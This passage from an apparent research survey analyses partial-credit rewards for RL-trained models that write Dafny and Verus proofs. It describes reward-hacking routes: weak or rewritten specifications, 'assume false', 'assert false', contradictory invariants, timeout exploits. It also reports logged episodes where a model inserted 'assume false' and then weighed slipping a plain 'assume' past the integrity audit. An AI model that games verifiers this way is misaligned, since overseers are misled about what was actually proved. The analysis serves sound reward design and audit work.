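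The other example is a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. Verus first reported one error, a failed invariant stating that the list of results always has length n. The invariant was wrong, since the list grows as the loop runs, and the system correctly deleted it. Verus then reported two errors, a possible overflow and an invariant that the loop did not preserve. Both were probably there before, hidden by the deleted invariant. It contradicted another invariant, which gave the list's length as i, because i is less than n inside the loop. With contradictory invariants, the verifier could prove anything about the loop body, just as it can with the invariant `false`. A score based on the number of failures would have penalised the correct repair.

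Verus can also hide failures. When it finds a possible out-of-range index or overflow in an expression, it stops trying to prove properties that involve the expression, so fixing the first error may reveal several more. AutoVerus therefore accepts a repair that reduces the number of errors of the targeted type without losing any verified function, even if the total number of errors rises. Yang and colleagues write that even human experts find it very difficult to rank several imperfect repairs.

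*VerMCTS*, by Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues, uses partial verification more cautiously. It builds a program piece by piece in Dafny or Coq, another proof language, and keeps partial programs in a search tree. A language model extends a partial program until the verifier can check it. If the check passes, the system adds the extension to the tree and records +1; otherwise it discards the extension and records −1.

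A failing score is more informative than a passing one. The system only appends text, so a beginning that fails can never become a correct program, and its true value is −1. A beginning that passes may still have no correct completion. For example, a function may satisfy its own checks but make a later lemma impossible to prove. Brandfonbrener and colleagues therefore treat the score as an upper bound on a beginning's value, and they prove that it is never lower than the expected value of the extensions the model would write. An obligation ratio guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound, since a program may need only one more line despite a low ratio, or a new algorithm despite a high one.

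The optimistic score was enough to guide the search. On 15 problems, with a budget of 5,000 generated tokens, *VerMCTS* raised the success rate by about 30 percentage points over repeatedly sampling whole programs. It also beat a tree search that called the verifier only on finished programs. Checking unfinished programs therefore helps find proofs, at least on small problems with several steps. Brandfonbrener and colleagues list as limitations that the verifier can check a Dafny program only one whole function at a time and that the score involves no lookahead.

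### A direct test of the score

A more direct test would be to group failed programs by score and measure how many in each group reach a proof after the same amount of extra work. Li and colleagues ran a similar check on the splitting score in *Goedel-Code-Prover* and found that the score separated solved from unsolved problems fairly well. Ma and colleagues have not reported such a check for the obligation ratio. In their GRPO runs, the average reward and the verified rate rose together, but that can happen even if the reward often misranks individual failures.

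Ma and colleagues' logs contain most of the data for such a test. In 165 of 1,589 held-out episodes of DafnyBench code generation, the policy's own program failed but verified after the frozen annotation model rewrote its annotations. These were about 27 percent of the policy's failures. The programs were close to a proof in a practical sense, because the code was right and another model could finish the annotations. If the obligation ratio measures closeness, they should have had higher ratios than the programs that still failed after the rewrite. Ma and colleagues don't report this comparison.

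The models with 4 to 14 billion parameters often write correct invariants but run out of turns before the proof is complete. A higher ratio may therefore reflect real progress even when the model doesn't finish the proof.

### Functions that verify separately but not together

Programs with several functions add another gap between partial success and a complete proof. *Local Success Does Not Compose* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced DafnyCOMP, a benchmark in which models write specifications for Dafny programs with two to five interacting functions. The paper's project page, which covers 300 programs and 13 models, reports 99 percent syntactic correctness and 7 percent successful verification. A reward for code that compiles would therefore be close to its maximum even though the programs almost never verify.

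Xu and colleagues identify fragile specifications, mismatches between the implementation and the proof, and unstable reasoning as recurring problems. A specification can be too weak for the code that depends on it. Suppose a function returns the largest element of an array, and its postcondition guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element. The function verifies, but its caller fails because the caller's proof also requires the result to be in the array. Half of the functions verify, yet the fix is to strengthen the postcondition of the function that verified and prove that function again.

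Ma and colleagues avoid part of this problem by fixing the specification in advance in their tasks, but it can still arise with lemmas and loop invariants that the model writes. DafnyCOMP doesn't test an obligation ratio, so its results can't show how often a high ratio would mislead on such programs.

### When a safe partial score is worth more than an attempt at a proof

Even a score that ranks failures correctly can discourage a model from finishing, as in the earlier choice between cautious annotations and an ambitious invariant. Suppose the safe submission again earns 0.9, but the risky one now earns 0.2 instead of 0 when it fails. If the risky submission verifies with probability p and a complete proof pays B, it has the higher average when

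$$pB + (1-p)\cdot 0.2 > 0.9, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p > \frac{0.7}{B-0.2}$$

| Reward for a complete proof | Chance of verifying needed to justify the risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 10 | 7.1% |
| 23 | 3.1% |

Without a bonus, a proof earns a reward of 1, and a model that maximises its average reward should settle for the partial proof unless it is almost sure of completing the full one. The bonus of 2 in Ma and colleagues' score lowers the chance of success needed to justify trying for a full proof to 25 percent. Their largest model started on SWE-Proof repair with a success rate of 3.1 percent, and at that rate the reward for a proof would have to be about 23 to justify the attempt.

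In GRPO, a larger bonus helps less than the table suggests, because the method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take a group with four safe attempts and four risky ones. If no risky attempt verifies, each safe attempt has an advantage of +1 and each risky one −1. If exactly one verifies and the bonus is enormous, that attempt gets about +2.65, the most a bonus can give it, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. Averaged over all possible outcomes in such a group, training favors the risky strategy only if it verifies more than about 34 percent of the time, with a reward of 3 for a proof. Raising the bonus can't bring that threshold below about 25 percent.

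Dividing by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation restores the thresholds in the table. Wang and colleagues use a fixed divisor in VeRPO, and it scored 0.1 to 2.4 points higher than the standard deviation on all five of their test sets. Keeping the best of several submissions, as Ma and colleagues do, also weakens the conflict.

### Completion bonuses and scheduled credit

A completion bonus also reduces the influence of partial credit as the model improves. In a group with rewards of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 3, the three failures have advantages of −0.85, −0.57 and −0.28. If the proof's reward is 23 instead, their advantages are −0.61, −0.58 and −0.54, so the differences between the failures almost disappear. In a group without a proof, partial credit alone determines the ranking. Misranked failures therefore do the most harm early in training and on the hardest tasks.

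A designer can also change the reward on a schedule. Sijwali and Saha presented an early version of this idea at the LCTES conference in June 2026, in *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)*. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model to write ordinary code, with partial credit for valid syntax, running without a crash and producing output. A second part of the reward discouraged unsafe shortcuts.

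Their schedule began with a pass-or-fail reward and moved to partial credit, the reverse of what one might expect. On 100 test problems, 63 percent of the resulting programs had valid syntax, compared with 27 percent for a model trained with partial credit from the start. A model trained only on the pass-or-fail reward did worse than one that had only imitated examples. The scheduled model passed at least one test on 9 percent of problems. These measures are close to what the partial credit rewarded, and passing one test is far from solving a problem, so the results provide little evidence about complete programs and none about proofs.

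The more obvious schedule for proofs would start with the obligation ratio and gradually withdraw it. In GRPO, multiplying the ratio by a factor that shrinks during training isn't enough to do this. When every attempt in a group fails without a penalty, the factor shrinks the gaps between rewards and their standard deviation equally, so the advantages stay the same. In those groups, partial credit would keep its full influence until the factor was almost zero, then vanish abruptly. To withdraw it gradually, a designer would have to divide by a fixed number instead of the standard deviation, or apply the graded reward to fewer and fewer tasks.

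## Can a model earn partial credit without proving anything?

A model can exploit any verifier reward by making the verifier's task easier. It can take advantage of a weak specification, rewrite a strong one, or tell the verifier to assume a claim instead of proving it. These all produce a full pass, so they work equally well against pass-or-fail and graded rewards. Counting obligations adds another exploit, because a score based on reported failures also rises when failures go unreported. An attempt can then earn credit for obligations that the verifier never proved.

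### A training run with weak specifications

Max Tan's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, describes a run with a graded reward in which the specifications turned out to be the bigger problem. Tan trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 618 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises, in a version translated into Dafny. Each prompt contained the task in English, a formal specification and an empty method, and the model had one attempt to fill the method in. The reward had three levels:

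$$r = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{the program builds and verifies} \\ 0.1 & \text{it builds but does not verify} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A program builds if Dafny can compile it with verification switched off. Programs that changed a `requires` or `ensures` clause, or that contained `assume false` or `{:verify false}`, got 0.

The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 before training to 0.581 at its best, and ended at 0.539. Tan reports the rise as 2.2 to 58.1 percent, but these figures include the credit for building, so they aren't the share of programs that verify. If v is that share and b is the share that only build, then v + 0.1b = 0.581 at the peak. Since b can't exceed 1 − v, v must be between 53.4 and 58.1 percent. The credit for building therefore adds at most 4.7 points, and most of the gain came from programs that Dafny accepted.

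On some tasks, Dafny's acceptance meant very little. At each checkpoint, the training software logged the model's answers to five held-out problems. Tan read these answers and found three patterns, but the thesis doesn't count how often each one occurred.

| Pattern | Example | Earns a pass-or-fail reward? |
|---|---|---|
| The postcondition is too weak | A packing problem requires only that the result is at least 0, and the program returns 0 | Yes |
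| The specification contains the answer | The specification defines a function that computes the remaining area of a farm, and the program returns its value | Yes |
| The program only builds | The answer is a valid Dafny template without a proof | No |

Only the last pattern comes from the staged credit. The other two come from the specifications, and a pass-or-fail reward would have given them full reward. The staged credit may have helped the model discover those two by first teaching it to write valid Dafny, but Tan didn't train a pass-or-fail model for comparison. In a group where nothing verifies, GRPO also gives a small staged credit as much influence as a large one.

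Tan then filtered the tasks using ratings from Claude Opus 4.5, which scored each one from 0 to 3 on its difficulty, how well the specification matched the English description, and how much of the solution the specification gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of the 2,334 Dafny tasks in the Vericoding benchmark, but only 196 of its 677 APPS tasks, which suggests that the first run had trained mostly on unsuitable problems.

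| Training run | Model | Measure on held-out tasks | Before | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS tasks, one attempt | 7B | Average reward | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks, one attempt | 7B | Average reward | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks, up to four attempts | 30B | Share verified | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

Training with several attempts raised a 30B model's verified pass rate from 5.4 to 31.1 percent, where 31.1 percent is the share of tasks it verified within four attempts. The thesis's abstract gives the starting rate as 9.7 percent, but that figure is the average reward of a 7B model with one attempt.

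The 9.7 percent may not include any proofs. A model that wrote valid Dafny for 97 percent of the tasks and verified none of them would have the same average reward. The average reward on the training tasks also ended close to 0.1, at 0.090, which would fit a model that writes programs that build but don't verify. At its best point in the same run, the model must have verified at least 16 percent of the held-out tasks, so it had lost some of that ability by the end.

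In the run with four attempts, the model saw Dafny's error messages after each failure. A proof on attempt t earned a reward of 0.75^(t−1), to encourage early success. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier incurred a penalty of 0.5. Programs that built without verifying still earned 0.1. The share of attempts that built rose from about 5 to 67 percent, while the share that verified rose from 1 or 2 percent to about 10 percent.

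The model rarely used the error messages to repair a proof. In 320 logged validation episodes, it verified 87 programs on the first attempt and only three after a failure. In more than half of the training episodes that began with a failed attempt, its later answers shrank to almost nothing. In one of them, the first attempt was a loop with an invariant that Dafny could not prove on entry, and the second was an empty method body. Both built but failed to verify, so both earn 0.1 on the reward scale. Tan doesn't blame the staged credit for this collapse, but the credit gave the model no incentive to submit an unfinished repair rather than an empty method.

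### Testing the specification

Huang and colleagues respond to weak specifications with another graded reward. In their system, SpecRL, the model receives a working Dafny program and writes its specification and proof annotations. To measure how much the specification rules out, SpecRL uses tests that it builds before training:

1. A language model suggests inputs, and SpecRL runs the program to record the correct outputs.
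2. The language model suggests wrong outputs for the same inputs. The program always gives the same output for a given input, so it can never produce these.
3. During training, SpecRL checks how many of the wrong outputs the new specification rejects.

For example, a method `Max` returns the largest element of an array, or −1 if the array is empty. A weak specification requires a non-empty array and guarantees only that the result is at least as large as every element. A stronger one accepts any array and also guarantees that the result is one of the array's elements if the array is not empty.

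| Input | Correct output | Wrong output | Weak specification | Stronger specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | accepts | rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| [ ] | −1 | 99 | accepts | accepts |
| Share rejected | | | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The weak specification doesn't cover empty arrays, so SpecRL treats it as accepting any output for them. A model therefore can't improve its test score by adding preconditions that exclude difficult inputs.

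SpecRL gives a reward of 0.05 if it can extract Dafny code from the answer, another 0.15 if the code compiles and another 0.30 if it verifies. A specification that verifies also earns 0.50 times the share of wrong outputs it rejects. SpecRL gives no reward if the model changes the program or adds an `assume` statement.

Huang and colleagues tested the trained models on 232 programs derived from programming contests. They compared SpecRL with a fine-tuned model and with a version of the reward used in *Re:Form*, which gives the last 0.50 only if the specification is provably at least as strong as a reference. The table shows the results for a 7B model with eight attempts per program.

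| Training | Programs verified | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 11.2% | 21.4% |
| Reference-based reward | 14.2% | 20.0% |
| SpecRL | 16.8% | 27.0% |

The gains over fine-tuning reported in the paper's abstract, 49.96 and 26.46 percent, are relative increases, and both are just under six percentage points in absolute terms. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger specifications also help programs verify, because a weak specification can block the proofs of methods that rely on it.

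One method in the SpecRL case study searches a list for an item and reports whether it found one. The reference specification restricts only the answer "found", so it rejects two of eight wrong outputs. The model trained with the reference-based reward added a condition for the first item in the list. This made its specification stronger than the reference, which earned the full reward under a yes-or-no comparison, although the specification rejected only five of the wrong outputs. SpecRL's graded score kept rewarding improvements beyond that point, and its specification covered the whole list and rejected all eight.

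In another experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the verification stage for a 1.5B model and rewarded rejected outputs directly, so the graded part of the reward no longer depended on a proof. With one attempt per program, the rejection rate rose from 22.2 to 29.4 percent, but the share of programs that verified fell below the fine-tuned model's 1.7 percent. A specification can reject wrong outputs by rejecting correct ones too, and in the extreme case, `ensures false` rejects everything. The model had learned to earn partial credit while proving fewer programs, and rewarding test results only after a full proof prevented this.

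The tests have limits that a proof requirement doesn't remove:

- Each program has about 12 tests, so a specification can reject every listed wrong output and still allow others. The tests also stay the same throughout training, which leaves some risk of fitting the stored cases.
- Dafny must be able to run the specification as code. This excludes some specifications with quantifiers over unlimited ranges, for example. Checking the tests with the verifier instead would avoid the restriction, but it took eight times as long.
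- The program itself defines which outputs are correct. For the faulty version of `Sum` with the two lines of its loop body swapped, the best-scoring specification would say that the result is n(n+1)/2, because that is what the faulty program returns.

### The integrity audit

When the task supplies the specification, the integrity audit of Ma and colleagues checks every submission in two ways.

*Specification comparison.* The audit compares the submission's method signatures, preconditions, postconditions, termination measures and related type declarations with the originals. It compares content rather than text, so the model may change formatting, comments, local variable names or the order of independent clauses. The audit rejects a weaker postcondition, an extra precondition, a narrower type or a missing clause. In annotation repair, it also rejects changes to the executable code.

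To check the proof, the audit removes comments and strings from the program and scans the rest for three kinds of construct: statements that make the solver assume a claim, lemmas or axioms without a proof, and directives that exclude code from verification. It compares the result with the supplied program and flags only those that the model added.

The audit has to override the verifier's result because the verifier checks only the program it receives. In one logged episode, the model submitted an essentially empty program, and Dafny reported success because there was nothing to prove. The logged obligation ratio of 0.4 would have outscored many real attempts, but the penalty of 1 for changing the specification lowered the score to −0.6.

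In another episode, no program could meet the specification. A method `q` receives two numbers, x and y, with y − x greater than 2, and must return a natural number z with x < z² < y. For x = 4 and y = 8, no such number exists, because 2² = 4 and 3² = 9. The model found this counterexample and wrote `assume false` in the body of `q`, which lets Dafny prove anything that follows. Dafny reported that the whole program verified, and the obligation ratio was 1.0.

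This program would have earned the full 3 points under a reward based on the verifier alone. The audit deducted 3 for the assumption and 1 for leaving out another method that the specification required, for a score of 1 − 1 − 3 = −3. In its next turn, the model considered whether an ordinary `assume` would pass the check that `assume false` had failed, but it reached the response limit before submitting anything. According to Ma and colleagues, behaviour like this is why the penalty is well below the score for submitting nothing.

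Before training, the models failed the audit on 10 to 45 percent of their DafnyBench submissions, but not all of these failures were attempts to cheat. In one logged repair episode, the audit rejected a submission because the model had rewritten a `for` loop as a `while` loop. The failure rate fell in every DafnyBench run, to nearly zero for the 35B model, and ended at 0.4 percent in that model's run on SWE-Proof code generation.

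These rates cover only what the audit can detect. Ma and colleagues point out that the specification comparison has a known correct answer, while the proof check depends on a list of forbidden constructs for each language. If a list omits a construct that should be forbidden, a model can use it without changing the failure rate.

The specification comparison may also have a gap. In code generation, the environment removes the bodies of functions as well as methods, but the published description of what the audit compares doesn't mention function bodies. A postcondition might require the result to equal `Total(n)`, with the body of `Total` left for the model to write. The model could then define `Total(n)` as 0 and return 0. This would effectively change the specification, and it would earn a pass-or-fail reward as well as partial credit.

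### Failures missing from the report

The obligation ratio uses the number of failures in the verifier's report and counts all other obligations as proved, which works only if the report is complete.

Code that doesn't compile produces no failed obligations, which is why Ma and colleagues set its ratio to 0. A timeout is harder to score. The environment stops Dafny after 30 seconds and Nagini after 90, and by then the verifier may have reported only some of the failures, or none. The program can't earn the bonus for verifying, but Ma and colleagues don't say what obligation ratio it gets. If the environment applied the formula to a report with no failures, a model could earn full partial credit by writing an invariant that makes the verifier time out.

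Counting successes instead of failures would be safer. The environment would give credit for an obligation only if the verifier explicitly reported it as proved, so a missing result would earn nothing. Ma and colleagues take a similar precaution with complete proofs by checking the list of failures against the verifier's summary before treating a program as verified. The staged rewards of Tan and Huang and colleagues also depend on successes, because each stage requires a successful build or verification.

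Giving every timeout a ratio of 0 would close the loophole, but a nearly complete proof that needs 31 seconds would then score the same as a program with a missing brace. A separate time limit for each obligation would preserve credit for the ones the solver finished.

### How one failed claim can hide others

Even a complete report can contain too few failures. While Dafny tries to prove one obligation, it assumes others, including assertions it has already failed to prove. AdaCore's *Assertion Pragmas* describes similar behaviour in GNATprove, a verifier for the SPARK language, which checks an assertion and then relies on it when analysing the code that follows. This spares programmers a long list of messages about one mistake. But one false claim can also make other obligations pass, so a score based on the number of failures can count too few.

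The shortest example is a version of `Sum` with no loop:

```
method Sum(n: int) returns (s: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures s == n*(n-1)/2
{
  assert false;
  s := 7;
}
```

Dafny would report that it can't prove the assertion, then assume `false`, from which the postcondition follows. In code generation, the task's fixed count of obligations includes only the postcondition, not the failed assertion that the model added. The obligation ratio would be 1.0, the highest score for a program that doesn't verify. A correct loop that lacked only the upper bound on i would score 0.

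The proof check might not stop this, because it searches for claims that the verifier accepts without checking, and Dafny does check an `assert`. In a logged code-generation episode, the audit accepted two submissions that contained `assert false`. The model had a plausible reason to write it, since programmers use `assert false` to mark a point that execution should never reach, and the model had placed it after a search that the specification guaranteed would succeed.

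In that episode, a wrong program also outscored a correct one in a real case. The task was to find the first two numbers in an array that add up to a target. At first, the model's program searched inwards from both ends of the array, which works only if the array is sorted. For [1, 5, 2] and a target of 6, it misses the pair 1 and 5. The model's third submission used two nested loops and was correct, but lacked the loop invariants.

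| Submission | Implementation | Failures in Dafny's report | Obligation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wrong | Four, all for the model's own invariants | 1.0 |
| Third | Correct | Two for postconditions, one for `assert false` | 0.67 |

The first program's invariants stated almost everything the postconditions required. Dafny couldn't prove the invariants, but it assumed them when checking the postconditions. One invariant also required i to be less than j, while the loop ends only when it isn't. After the loop, the verifier therefore had contradictory assumptions and could prove anything. The episode still succeeded because the frozen annotation model completed the proof of the third program. But in a group where every attempt failed, GRPO would have favoured the first program.

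The problem remains even when each obligation is checked separately, as Ma and colleagues do, because a claim that fails its own check can still be assumed in the others. The third attempt in the repair episode about a repeated key reached a ratio of 1.0 this way.

Hidden probes have the same weakness. Writing `invariant false` lets the verifier prove every probe at the top of that loop and everything after the loop, unlike the vacuous invariants that Ma and colleagues tried, which give the verifier no information.

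The invariant's own failure could in principle lower the score, but in one logged repair episode, a submission with an invariant that failed on entry to the loop still had a ratio of 1.0. In the next submission, the model dropped that invariant and kept three that Dafny could prove, and the ratio fell to 0.6. The first submission still had the lower total score because the audit had rejected it for changing the code.

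Method calls can also let the verifier prove false claims, because it assumes that the called method meets its specification. The task with the impossible method `q` includes another method, `strange`, whose postcondition is 1 = 2. Dafny can prove this postcondition if `strange` calls `q` with 4 and 8. A submission that leaves `q` unproved could therefore earn credit for proving that 1 equals 2.

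These examples show that the score can reward unproved claims, but no published account of a training run describes a model that learned to exploit this. When a model can complete the proof, the exploit earns less than verifying, which carries a bonus. The risk is greater on tasks where almost every attempt fails, since a ratio of 1.0 is then the best score in most groups. If a model were learning the exploit, training logs would show a rise in the share of failed, high-ratio submissions that contain an unproved annotation written by the model.

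A possible remedy is to delete every annotation that the verifier can't prove, rerun the verifier, and repeat until it can prove the rest. The environment would count the failed obligations only after that. The `assert false` version of `Sum` would drop from 1.0 to 0, and the third attempt in the repeated-key episode would return to 0.67. The environment could also withhold credit from a method until the methods it calls have verified.

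Deleting failed invariants would require several verifier runs per submission, and it would treat a nearly correct invariant as if the model had never written it. For example, an attempt at the repair version of `Sum` with two hidden probes might have `i < n` where it needs `i ≤ n`. If failed invariants don't count against the score, this attempt earns 1.0 under the existing method, because its assumptions contradict each other when the loop ends. After the deletion it would earn 0.33, the same as an attempt with no upper bound on `i`.
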